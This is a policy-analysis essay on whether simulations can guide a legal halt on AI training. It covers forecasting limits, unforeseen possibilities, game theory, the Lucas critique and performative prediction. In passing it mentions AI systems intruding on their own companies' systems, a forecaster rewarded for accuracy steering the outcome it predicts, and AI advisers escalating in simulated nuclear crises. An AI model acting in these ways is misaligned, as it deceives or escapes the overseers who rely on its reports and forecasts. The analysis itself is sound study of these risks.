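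Such models may also be unable to measure the limit at all. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) gave Pangu-Weather starting points with very small errors. Errors of that size grow quickly at first in a detailed physical model but not in Pangu-Weather, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that there was no limit. GraphCast may have the same fault. If so, its 30-day forecasts would partly reflect an atmosphere less sensitive to small errors than the real one.

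AI has therefore made weather forecasts better, but it has not been proven to extend how far ahead the weather can be predicted. It also had favourable conditions, because GraphCast learned from almost 40 years of weather records and its users find out within days whether a forecast was right.

### Margins, small tests and separate models

A safety margin is the simplest protection. If a model predicts that a rival needs 12 months to catch up, the government can choose a plan that still works if the rival needs five. The margin may have to be wide. Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the designers' best guess and almost twice the top of their range. A margin helps only if the planners know which direction of error is dangerous. A longer halt, for example, might be safer if rivals are slow but riskier if they are close behind.

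Physical tests can expose errors that nobody would find by inspecting the model. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator that could measure nitrogen fusion directly, using a few nuclei at a time. Bravo was also a test, but the step was so large that the test itself did the damage. For the halt, a small step might be to stop training at one data centre for a weekend and see whether inspectors on site can tell that it has stopped. Such a drill would reveal little about how a rival state would behave during a real six-month halt. Ord and colleagues suggest a related check. A model that predicts rare disasters often also predicts smaller, more frequent ones, which analysts can compare with what happens.

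Independent arguments protect against errors that no margin or test has caught. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for using three, each covering the case where the one before it fails. According to several theories, any black holes would vanish at once. If those theories are wrong, black holes that lasted would probably keep their electric charge, and any danger from them would already have been seen in natural ones made by cosmic rays. If that is wrong too, the long survival of dense stars puts a limit on how fast a black hole could grow.

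The benefit of using several models depends on their failing for different reasons. If two models each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, both are flawed only 1% of the time. But if half of that 10% comes from an assumption they share, both are flawed about 5.3% of the time. Adding eight more models with the same shared assumption would reduce the chance that all of them are flawed only to about 5%.

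Models written by separate authors don't necessarily have independent errors either. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

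Language models are likely to be less independent than those programmers, because they share much of their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

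If a ministry asks five language models to write five simulations of the halt, all five may therefore share the same assumptions. The ministry would learn more from models built from different evidence: an economist's model of research, an engineer's count of chips and power stations, and a game in which diplomats play the rival. The teams should finish before they see one another's results, and a language model could then help find out why the results differ.

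## Possibilities nobody has listed

Models built by separate teams from different evidence can all omit the same event. An economist, an engineer and a group of diplomats might each study how a rival could respond to the halt without considering that the rival might tamper with the warning sign.

### Unaware or merely doubtful

Being unaware of an event is different from thinking it very unlikely, because an official who gives it even a one in a million chance has considered it. Formally, an analyst divides a total probability of 1 among a set of possible states, S. A state the analyst is unaware of isn't in S, so it gets no probability, and the analyst doesn't know that there is anything to find out.

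The difference between giving a possibility a low probability and never listing it matters most when evidence arrives. Suppose an inspector sees a 0.1% chance that a company is faking its safety reports, then finds a computer log that is a thousand times more likely if the reports are fake than if they are genuine. By Bayes' rule, the probability of faking rises to about 50%. An inspector who has never thought of faking has no probability to update. That inspector has to explain the log by something already on the list, such as a clerical error, and may become more confident of the wrong explanation.

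Experts can be badly wrong about a possibility they have considered. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, recalls that the physicist Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate, thought it "highly improbable" that there was much subatomic energy to tap. But in another of Rescher's examples, the ancient owner of a sword could not have wondered whether it conducted electricity, because nobody then had the concept.

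A simulation can give weight only to outcomes that its rules allow. If a program lets a rival only join a halt, ignore it or wait, sabotage will never occur, no matter how many times the program is run. A reader could easily mistake that result for evidence that sabotage is unlikely.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a simulation of the Vietnam War that Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell published in 1968. The Tet offensive, a wave of surprise attacks across South Vietnam early that year, upset its predictions. Milstein and Mitchell considered how later studies might include the factors that had led to the offensive. MacIntyre objected that no complete list of factors exists at the start of such a war, and that one seems to have existed only in hindsight. Adding the missing factor is still worthwhile, but it doesn't prepare the model for a different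 kind of surprise.

He makes a related point about a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg, which a moderately good player can win as General Lee, who lost the real battle. The player knows from the start which units will fight, on what ground and for roughly how long, and Lee knew none of this. Similarly, players in a game about the halt learn from their briefing sheets who the actors are and what the crisis is about. Real officials would have to work that out for themselves.

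### Schelling's impossibility theorem

In a 1987 chapter, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", Thomas Schelling argued that games have one advantage over solitary analysis. He wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an "impossibility theorem" in the passage, which Conversable Economist (2020) reprints.

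The remark is nearly a tautology, but it limits only what one person can list, and a second person may think of what the first one missed. A Horse of Peas (2007) gives extracts from a 1964 exchange at RAND in which Schelling compared the problem to drawing a picture with a face hidden in it. The artist can't stop seeing the face, and so can't judge how hard it is to find. Someone who drafts a halt law has the same difficulty judging whether a loophole is obvious, and has to show the draft to somebody else.

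Schelling thought that a team working together could not replace a game either. He wanted at least two groups to plan separately, without seeing all of each other's information. But even many rounds between separate teams miss some possibilities. After years of games at Newport, Nimitz named kamikaze attacks as the thing nobody had foreseen.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of the future is impossible to predict, however many people help list the possibilities. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argues against the belief, which Popper attributed to Marx among others, that history follows laws that let people predict its course. Its central argument has two premises and a conclusion.

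1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and managing land.

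Popper's main reason for the second premise was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". An analyst who could write out next year's best training method would already have discovered it this year.

People can foresee a discovery or its effects without being able to make it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century but had no idea how to build it. Growth models of AI progress similarly predict how fast software will improve without describing any new algorithms.

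Mises Wire also objects more directly that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge people don't have now, so it is trivially true that they don't have it. The definition doesn't prove that any such knowledge exists. A professor might similarly tell a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Mises Wire accepts, however, that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount, and thinks this will probably continue. The second premise then rests on extensive experience rather than on logic.

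Popper allowed for some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. His argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that people can't predict the parts of history that depend on the content of a discovery. An analyst of the halt can reasonably predict that developers will need fewer chips each year for the same result, and can work out how that would affect inspections, but can't predict whether a new idea will let developers train AI without leaving traces that today's inspectors would recognise.

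### MacIntyre's wheel

MacIntyre's version, in chapter 8 of *After Virtue*, concerns inventions that need a new concept. In the Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will soon invent the wheel. The other asks what a wheel is. By describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, the first person invents the wheel, so nobody can invent it later.

The television example is a weaker objection to this version, since people could describe pictures sent over a distance using ideas they already had. But this version also applies to fewer inventions, because it covers only those that need a new concept. A faster chip doesn't need one, so the argument gives no reason to think it unpredictable.

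A vague prediction can be safe even when the invention is radical. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Rescher explains that a forecast becomes less secure as it becomes more detailed. For example, people can be almost certain that a tree is between 15 and 35 feet tall, but less sure that it is between 20 and 30. A government often needs only the vague version, because it can prepare for "a way of training that inspectors can't see" without knowing the method.

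### Saving some probability for surprises

The vaguest category is "none of the above". Suppose an analyst sees a 30% chance that the rival will join the halt, a 50% chance that the rival will ignore it and a 20% chance that the rival will wait. If the analyst then sets aside 10% for responses nobody has thought of and scales the rest down in proportion, the figures become 27%, 45%, 18% and 10%.

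The reserve shows how far a ranking depends on the list being complete. Suppose the halt scores an average of 5 points more than waiting across the listed responses. Those responses have 90% of the probability, so they give the halt a lead of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. The unlisted responses have the other 10%, so the halt loses that lead if it scores, on average, more than 45 points below waiting in those cases, because 0.1 × 45 = 4.5. An official can at least ask whether a 45-point gap is believable.

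Choosing the 10% is harder. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) treats the problem as one of sampling, in which a person draws one object after another and sometimes meets a kind never seen before. I. J. Good published a simple estimate for such cases in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The chance that the next object is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of objects drawn. If players make 200 moves for the rival, and 12 are of kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next move is of a new kind is about 6%.

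That figure applies only to the next move by similar players in the same game, and the real rival may choose from a different range of moves. Rescher contrasts undiscovered knowledge with undiscovered oil. Geologists can estimate how much oil is undiscovered because they know the size of the Earth, but nobody has a comparable total for ideas. The reserve also doesn't describe what the surprise would be or how well each plan would do if it happened, and the 45 points are a threshold rather than an estimate.

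### When a new possibility appears

People sometimes think of a new possibility before it happens. Suppose the government, after reading reports of human wargames, realises for the first time that the rival might sabotage the leading company's models. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add this possibility, because it only moves probability among those already on the list.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative likelihoods. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the formula

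π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

Here E and F are any two events the person already knew about, and π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery. Suppose the government starts again from 30% for joining, 50% for ignoring and 20% for waiting, with no reserve, and then gives sabotage a 20% chance. The old possibilities share the remaining 80%, so joining falls to 24%, ignoring to 40% and waiting to 16%. The ratio of joining to ignoring is still 3 to 5.

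The rule doesn't determine the 20% probability of sabotage, and the ratios may also need to change. A rival that can sabotage its competitor's models has less reason to join a halt, so the discovery might make joining less likely relative to ignoring or waiting. *Unforeseen Evidence* develops a more general rule, in which a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities. If the government learned about the sabotage from a document showing that the rival had decided never to join, it would set the probability of joining to zero. With sabotage still at 20%, ignoring and waiting would keep their ratio of 5 to 2 and become about 57% and 23%.

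In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) propose another alternative, in which a discovery can increase or reduce uncertainty. People may become less certain because they don't know how to interpret the new possibility, or more certain because they have learned something about their own blind spots.

Someone who points out a possibility may have a motive for doing so. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers this problem when one party learns of new possibilities from another. A company that wants to defeat the halt might tell ministers every way the halt could go wrong and mention none of the dangers of waiting. Ministers who added each item to their list and kept the old ratios would end up with a list the company had largely written. They can't ignore what the company tells them either, since some of it may be true.

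### A fourth future for the regret table

The earlier regret table contained three futures, and the prepared halt did best because its largest regret was only 15. Suppose somebody now points out that a company could manipulate the warning sign by keeping its reported results just below the level that triggers action. Inspectors would see nothing wrong, so the government would not use the powers it had prepared.

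The scores in the new column are invented, like the others. Waiting scores 40, since it never depended on the sign. The binding rule scores 50 because it responds to ambiguous signs that are harder to hide. The prepared halt scores only 15 because it relies on clear signposts. Regrets are again in brackets.

| Plan | Slow progress | Fast, with warning | Fast, without warning | Sign manipulated | Largest regret |
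|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 90 (0) | 50 (25) | 10 (45) | 40 (10) | 45 |
| Binding halt rule | 60 (30) | 70 (5) | 55 (0) | 50 (0) | 30 |
| Prepared halt | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 40 (15) | 15 (35) | 35 |

The binding rule now has the smallest maximum regret, at 30 compared with 35 for the prepared halt, even though none of the original scores has changed. The government would not have foreseen this by reserving 10% for "none of the above", because the change comes from how unevenly the new future affects the plans.

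Once the possibility is on the list, the government can respond to it, for example with independent measurements. If these raised the prepared halt's score in the fourth future from 15 to above 20 and left the other scores almost unchanged, the prepared halt would again have the smallest maximum regret.

Analysts can look for such gaps by listing effects instead of causes. A model is either dangerous or not, and the government either sees the sign or doesn't. Every possible future falls into one of these four combinations, including futures that depend on inventions nobody can yet describe. The analysts can then ask what might lead to each combination. But a complete list can hide important differences. If the sign comes too late or a company suppresses it, the government faces a dangerous model without warning, yet the prepared halt scores 40 in one case and 15 in the other.

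### Whether AI can list what people miss

Schelling's limit depends on who is making the list, so an AI system might help by being a different kind of mind. It has absorbed far more text than any official could read, and it can keep making suggestions without tiring. Language models can also, in principle, write any sentence, unlike the program that allows only three responses. But an idea that a model would produce once in a billion attempts is in practice missing from its list.

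Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments also apply to AI. MacIntyre imagined computers able to simulate much of human behaviour and concluded that they too would be unable to predict radically new concepts. An AI system that described next year's training method in detail would have invented it early. That would be a remarkable achievement, but there would still be later methods it had not invented. Asking vintage models about inventions made after their training cutoff would test how far ahead such a system can predict.

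Experiments on AI-generated ideas have measured how novel individual ideas are and, separately, how much a set of ideas varies. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write research ideas or to review them without knowing their origin. The reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. But when the AI generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200, or 5%, remained after near-duplicates were removed.

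The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a person or the AI. After reviewers saw the finished projects, scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, including on novelty, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared.

Using several models may add less variety than hoped. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may give more varied answers. But the larger and more accurate models in the study by Kim, Garg and colleagues made especially similar mistakes, so greater ability doesn't guarantee more variety.

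For the halt, a model that produced 200 distinct ways to defeat the law would still be very useful, since few committees would think of so many. Officials should write their own list before they see the model's, partly because the overlap helps them estimate how many possibilities both lists missed. Suppose the officials list 40 possibilities and the model lists 50, with 20 in common, so that together they have found 70. The officials thought of 20 of the model's 50, or 40%. If the lists are independent, this suggests that the officials' 40 possibilities are about 40% of all those that exist. There would then be about 100 in total, with about 30 missing from both lists.

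The true number is probably higher than the estimate. The model learned from human writing, so it tends to find the same obvious possibilities as the officials. The larger overlap makes the combined list look more complete than it is. The estimate also leaves out anything that neither the officials nor the model could have thought of.

Someone also has to decide which of the model's suggestions deserve attention. Officials can check a suggested loophole against the wording of the law in an afternoon, but they have no similar way to check a suggestion about what a rival government might do. The research ideas that impressed reviewers on paper lost much of their appeal once people tried them.

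## Other actors' choices and forecasts that change events

Even if the government could list every way a rival might respond to the halt, it wouldn't know which to expect. The rival may have secretly chosen already, or it may not have decided yet. Its decision may also depend on what it expects others to do, including the government trying to predict it. More intelligence or simulation helps with some of these problems much more than others.

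### Secrets and decisions nobody has made

A secret training programme is a hidden fact that spies, satellites or inspectors might find, but more simulation can't reveal it. Some secrets last for years. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that was revealed in 2023 after years inside critical American infrastructure. He adds that secrecy within a government keeps its own analysts from learning everything their side knows.

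A decision that nobody has made yet is harder to discover. Suppose the rival's president will decide in June whether to join the halt. In March, a spy who could read every file in the president's office might learn what the advisers recommend and what the president fears, but wouldn't find the decision. A simulation could use the spy's reports to work out which choices would serve the president's aims. Both would improve the odds of a correct guess, but the president could still do something unexpected.

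Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, studied this problem for the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. They found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises. The reasons were a shortage of data and the difficulty of modelling individuals, who may act on impulse or hide their intentions. The person who matters may not be a leader. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention the fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring, whom few intelligence agencies would have thought worth tracking.

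The models Balakrishnan and colleagues reviewed could rate a country's instability years ahead and forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, months ahead. Predictions of exactly where something would happen worked only days or weeks ahead. They compare forecasting these events to forecasting forest fires, where people can track the dry wood and predict a fire's path without knowing when someone will strike the match. They recommend using AI to monitor signs of rising risk and to work out the possible consequences of a shock immediately after it happens. For the halt, an AI system could monitor the rival's chip purchases and, within hours of an announcement from its president, set out what might follow.

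AI forecasters have improved greatly since their report came out in April 2025, and by July 2026 they had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. They may now estimate the odds of the president's decision more accurately. But a good average score over hundreds of questions doesn't show that a forecaster can predict one leader's choice. While the president is undecided, even the best possible forecast might give one option only a 60% chance.

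Balakrishnan and colleagues also suggest that digital twins could come very close to capturing how leaders think. There is reason to doubt this, because the twins that Peng, Toubia and colleagues tested captured little of what made one person's answers differ from another's.

### A game with two stable outcomes

Some choices are hard to predict even when there are no secrets. Imagine that the government and its rival each decide whether to race to train more powerful models or to hold back. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each side, with the government's score first.

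| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Government races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In game theory, an equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing course alone. This game has two equilibria. If both states hold back, a state that switched to racing would lower its score from 4 to 3. If both race, a state that switched to holding back would lower its score from 2 to 0.

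Let q be the probability, in the government's view, that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is better only if

4q > 2 + q

which means that q must be above two-thirds. A government that is 60% confident in its rival should therefore race, even though both states would prefer to hold back together. The rival faces the same calculation. A spy who read all its files might learn only that it will hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that the government will.

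The outcome of a simulation of this game is determined by its assumptions about what the states expect. If both simulated states start out 70% confident in each other, both hold back. If they start out 60% confident, both race. Running the game 10,000 times with different levels of shared confidence doesn't remove the problem, because the analyst still has to choose the range of levels, and that choice changes the results. If the levels are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, both states hold back in about a third of the runs. If they are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, both hold back in about two-thirds.

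Intelligence gathering can still help check the scores, because the rival leadership's private discussions might reveal how much it values being ahead. If the rival actually values racing alone at 5, it will race whatever it expects the government to do, and reassurance will not change its mind.

Simulation can help compare ways of making it safer to hold back. Suppose inspections would expose a lone racer early, reducing its score from 3 to 2 and raising the other state's score from 0 to 1. The expected score for holding back would then be 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and the expected score for racing would be 2. To prefer holding back, each state would need to be only one-third confident that the other will hold back, down from two-thirds. The government can learn this without knowing exactly how confident the rival is.

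### The Lucas critique

Expectations also cause problems for models based on past behaviour. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the main economic models of his time made good short-term forecasts, but that simulations using them provided "no useful information" about the effects of alternative policies. The equations in these models described how firms and households had behaved under earlier policies. That behaviour depended partly on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change the relationships the equations described. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

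Lucas gave the example of a tax credit for firms that buy machines. A firm that thinks the credit is permanent has no reason to hurry, while one that expects it to end next year will buy now. In his model, the credit's effect on the number of machines firms want is proportional to

1 + k + (a − b)(1 − d)

Here k is the annual cost of capital, which Lucas set at 0.14, and d is the share of a machine's value lost each year, which he set at 0.15. If there is no credit this year, a is the chance that the government will introduce one next year. If there is a credit, b is the chance that it will continue.

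For a credit that firms did not expect but believe is permanent, a is about 0 and b is about 1, so the expression equals 0.29. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts a year, a is 0.2 and b is 0, so it equals 1.31. The same credit has about 4.5 times the effect in the second case. Economists at the time estimated the effect as if every tax change were permanent, so Lucas thought a temporary credit might have several times the effect they expected.

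A ministry could make a similar mistake if it based its model of the halt on the incidents of 2026, when companies disclosed intrusions by their own AI systems and decided for themselves how long to pause. Under an automatic halt, the same disclosure would stop their training by law, which would give them a reason to look less hard for incidents or to describe them as something else. If companies disclosed 90% of incidents before the law and 30% after it, the halt would begin only a third as often as the model predicted.

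Lucas explained that economic forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct recent errors. This worked well for forecasting the next few months but provided no evidence about the effects of a policy that nobody had tried.

The critique applies only to relationships that depend on people's decisions. A data centre needs the same amount of electricity before and after parliament passes a law, so a model of power use would still work. Lucas also thought economists could reliably estimate the effects of stable rules that people understood well. A halt with a published trigger is closer to such a rule than a general power to order pauses case by case. But when the United States introduced its tax credit in 1962, the policy was so new that it was hard to infer what rule firms thought the government was following, and the first halt would be at least as new.

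### Forecasts that alter their subject

A forecast can change people's expectations even if the policy stays the same. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with authority would influence the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give an everyday example. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

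Suppose the government publishes the probability that some company will break the halt in its first month. Without a forecast, the probability is 80%. But the higher the forecast, the more inspectors the ministry sends, so the actual probability is

y = 0.8 − 0.5p

where p is the announced probability. Announcing 0.8 reduces the actual figure to 0.4. If the forecaster then announces 0.4, the actual figure becomes 0.6. The only announcement that proves correct is 0.533, because 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.533 = 0.533.

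Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a probability does, and responds continuously to the forecast. A continuous response means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof uses the gap between outcome and forecast, y − p. When the forecast is 0, the gap can't be negative, and when the forecast is 1, the gap can't be positive, because the outcome is a probability between 0 and 1. If the gap varies continuously with the forecast, it must therefore be zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts in the same year.

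The theorem holds even when repeated correction would never reach the right forecast. If the reaction were y = 1 − p, a forecaster who started at 0.8 and kept correcting would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, yet announcing 0.5 would be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani explained this in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), after the philosopher Roger Buck took their result to depend on the corrections converging.

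Finding the right number is much harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the ministry gave the forecast only half as much weight, the reaction would be y = 0.8 − 0.25p, and announcing 0.533 would produce 0.667. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

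### When no single forecast is correct

Government decisions often depend on thresholds, so a small change in a forecast can cause a large change in the response. Suppose the ministry sends extra inspectors only if the announced forecast is above 50%, and the chance that a company breaks the halt is 30% with them and 70% without them. No announced forecast can then be correct, because any forecast above 50% makes the actual chance 30%, and any forecast of 50% or less makes it 70%.

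Computer scientists study such problems under the name performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that founded the field. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that forecasters can overcome jumps like this by choosing between forecasts at random. In the inspector example, a forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 50% or 51%. Companies would then break the halt half the time on average, very close to the average forecast of 50.5%.

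However, a forecast can be correct on average and still be of little use. In one of Perdomo's examples, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a figure just above it will be right on average, but the event will happen about half the time and the expected Brier score will be 0.25. If the forecaster announces 0% instead, the event becomes 1% likely and the expected score improves to 0.01. The forecaster has become more accurate by changing the event's probability, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

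In the two-state game, steering could be dangerous. If both states fully believe a forecast that both will race, they will race and the forecast will be correct. The same is true of a forecast that both will hold back. Palacio-Vera similarly concludes that when everyone in a group wants to do what the others do, as in a bank run, a public forecast that people fully believe can come true even when no correct private forecast is possible. A forecaster with a perfect record might therefore have caused the race it predicted, and rewarding it for accuracy gives it no reason to prefer the better outcome.

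Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, look for ways to get accurate forecasts without giving the forecaster a reason to favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another. One is a prediction market in which each trader has only a small effect on the price. This removes the motive to steer the outcome, but the market may still settle on the forecast that leads to a race.

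Scoring forecasts by accuracy can also give useful warnings low scores. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that people sometimes make a prediction to change the outcome, as when doctors identify a patient at risk to prevent the illness. If a warning about sabotage leads a company to guard its models and the rival then gives up, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The government should therefore record what it did in response to each forecast. It could also keep forecasts private, but a rival might infer them from its actions.

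### Rivals who simulate each other

A rival may have a simulator of its own. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) begins with the simpler case in which only one player can simulate. That player can accept a deduction from its payoff to learn the other's choice in advance, then choose the best response.

In the two-state game, this could benefit both sides. Suppose the rival is certain that the government will simulate it accurately. The government's best response is to match the rival's choice, which gives the rival 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, so the rival does best by holding back. But this works only if the rival is sure that the government will run the simulation. If both states already expect a race, the government has no reason to pay for a simulation that would only confirm it, and both will race.

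Being predictable is a disadvantage when the players' interests conflict. Suppose the rival wants to hide a data centre at one of two sites and inspectors can visit only one. If the inspectors can simulate the rival's decision, they will always find the data centre. The rival can protect itself by choosing the site with a coin toss, since even a perfect simulation of its leaders would then be right only half the time.

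If both states have simulators, neither can simulate the other completely. The government's simulation would have to include the rival's simulation, which would include the government's, and so on without end. An analyst has to stop at some point and assume what one side expects, and in the two-state game that assumption determines the result.

States with equally good simulators might imitate each other. If both used the same AI adviser and gave it the same facts, each could use its own copy to predict the advice the other would probably get. This would help if the advice was to hold back and each state trusted the other to follow it. But any flaw in the adviser would push both states in the same direction, which would be dangerous if it recommended escalation as readily as the models escalated in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

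A state could also distort the data that its rival's simulator uses. If it knew the simulator relied on satellite images, it could leave its known data centres idle and train its models elsewhere. Balakrishnan and colleagues list hidden, poisoned and corrupted data as a critical technical challenge for AI warning systems. A better simulator doesn't necessarily reduce this risk, because officials who trust its results are more likely to act on false ones.

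### Confidence in winning

The most serious danger is that one state attacks because its simulations predict that it will lose. Drexler warns that one side's confidence in winning could provoke the other to strike first, and this applies even if the other side is wrong to think it is losing. He mentions one extreme response, a nuclear explosion at high altitude off the coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly harming people. The attacker might gamble that its adversary would respond in the same way rather than with a deadlier attack.

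Suppose a state values remaining secure at 100, being dominated at 0 and the likely result of striking first at 30. If it sees a 50% chance of being dominated, waiting is worth 50, so it waits. If a new simulation raises its estimate to 90%, waiting is worth only 10, so it strikes, as it would at any estimate above 70%. Even a perfectly accurate simulation could therefore lead to war, and an inaccurate one would have the same effect if the state's leaders believed it.

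A state that expects to lose could instead seek an agreement, which both sides should prefer to war. But the stronger side would have to promise not to exploit its advantage later, and the weaker side might not believe it. In Intelligence Rising, players about to lose the race sometimes attacked the leader, but real governments would have far more to lose than the players did.

Drexler expects lasting uncertainty to favour cooperation. In the two-state game, this depends on what the states are uncertain about. Doubts about who would win make racing alone less attractive. If they reduce its value from 3 to 2, a state needs to be only 50% confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 67%, before it does the same. Doubts about whether the rival will hold back make cooperation less likely, because they reduce that confidence. A government is likely to have both kinds of doubt. Drexler acknowledges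 part of the problem when he warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging may look like aggression to the other.

### Sharing the analysis

Drexler's proposals include "structured transparency", in which each side can check agreed facts about the other without seeing sensitive details. Under the halt, for example, inspectors might confirm that a data centre was not training a large model, but not see what else its computers were doing. If each state knew that the other had complied so far, both might be confident enough to keep complying.

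Rival states could also run some simulations together. They might test how quickly different inspection systems would detect cheating and look for one under which neither would gain by cheating. If they published the result, each would know that the other had seen it, which matters when each one's choice depends on what the other expects. They would still need an adviser or a model that both could trust.

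The likely winner of a war is a poor subject for joint analysis, because a clear answer could tempt the weaker side to strike first. Drexler suggests that states begin with narrow technical work on verification, safety standards and defence. He expects some of the resulting knowledge to have competitive uses too. For example, a method for finding hidden data centres would help inspectors enforce the halt but also help a military planner choose targets.

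## Aims, trust and the use of simulated results

Even if two rival states both trusted a simulator, the ministers of one government could still disagree, because they may want different things. They may also trust the simulator too much, or ignore it when it's right.

### Two plans with known outcomes

Suppose ministers use a perfect simulator to compare two plans, and all of them accept its results. If the government waits, the main benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines, arrive in 5 years and the risk of a catastrophe is 3%. If it orders the halt, the benefits take 7 years and the risk falls to 2%.

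The ministers still need an exchange rate between speed and safety. Let k be the number of years of delay that a minister would accept to remove one percentage point of risk. The total cost of a plan, measured in years, is then

delay + k × risk

so waiting costs 5 + 3k and the halt costs 7 + 2k.

| Years of delay accepted per point of risk (k) | Cost of waiting | Cost of the halt | Better plan |
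|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | Waiting |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | Neither |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | Halt |

The ranking reverses at k = 2, and ministers can't learn from the simulator whether k should be above or below 2. Any program that recommends a single best plan on these two measures has an exchange rate between them built in, even if its designers never thought about it. Ministers can avoid adopting that rate by accident by asking for the break-even value instead of a recommendation.

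### Factual disputes that look like disputes about aims

Many arguments that sound like clashes of values are partly about facts. Suppose two ministers would each accept up to three years of delay to cut the risk by one point, and a proposed halt would delay the benefits by two years. One minister thinks the halt would cut the risk by one point, which is worth three years of delay to her, so she supports it. The other thinks it would cut the risk by half a point, which is worth a year and a half to him, so he opposes it. She may accuse him of caring too little about safety, although they give it the same weight.

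When two people disagree about which plan to choose, a colleague could find out whether they differ over facts or aims by asking each which plan they would choose if the other's figures were right. If both would switch plans, the dispute is about facts, and better evidence might settle it. If neither would, the dispute is about aims.

Shulman thinks that false claims about the world have often supported positions on values. He told 80,000 Hours that some people opposed letting women into certain professions by claiming that women didn't want to enter them, in which case a ban would have had no purpose. The divine right of kings depended on the claim that God had given monarchs a mandate. Shulman expects AI to expose many such claims, and doubts that any political, religious or philosophical outlook would be unaffected.

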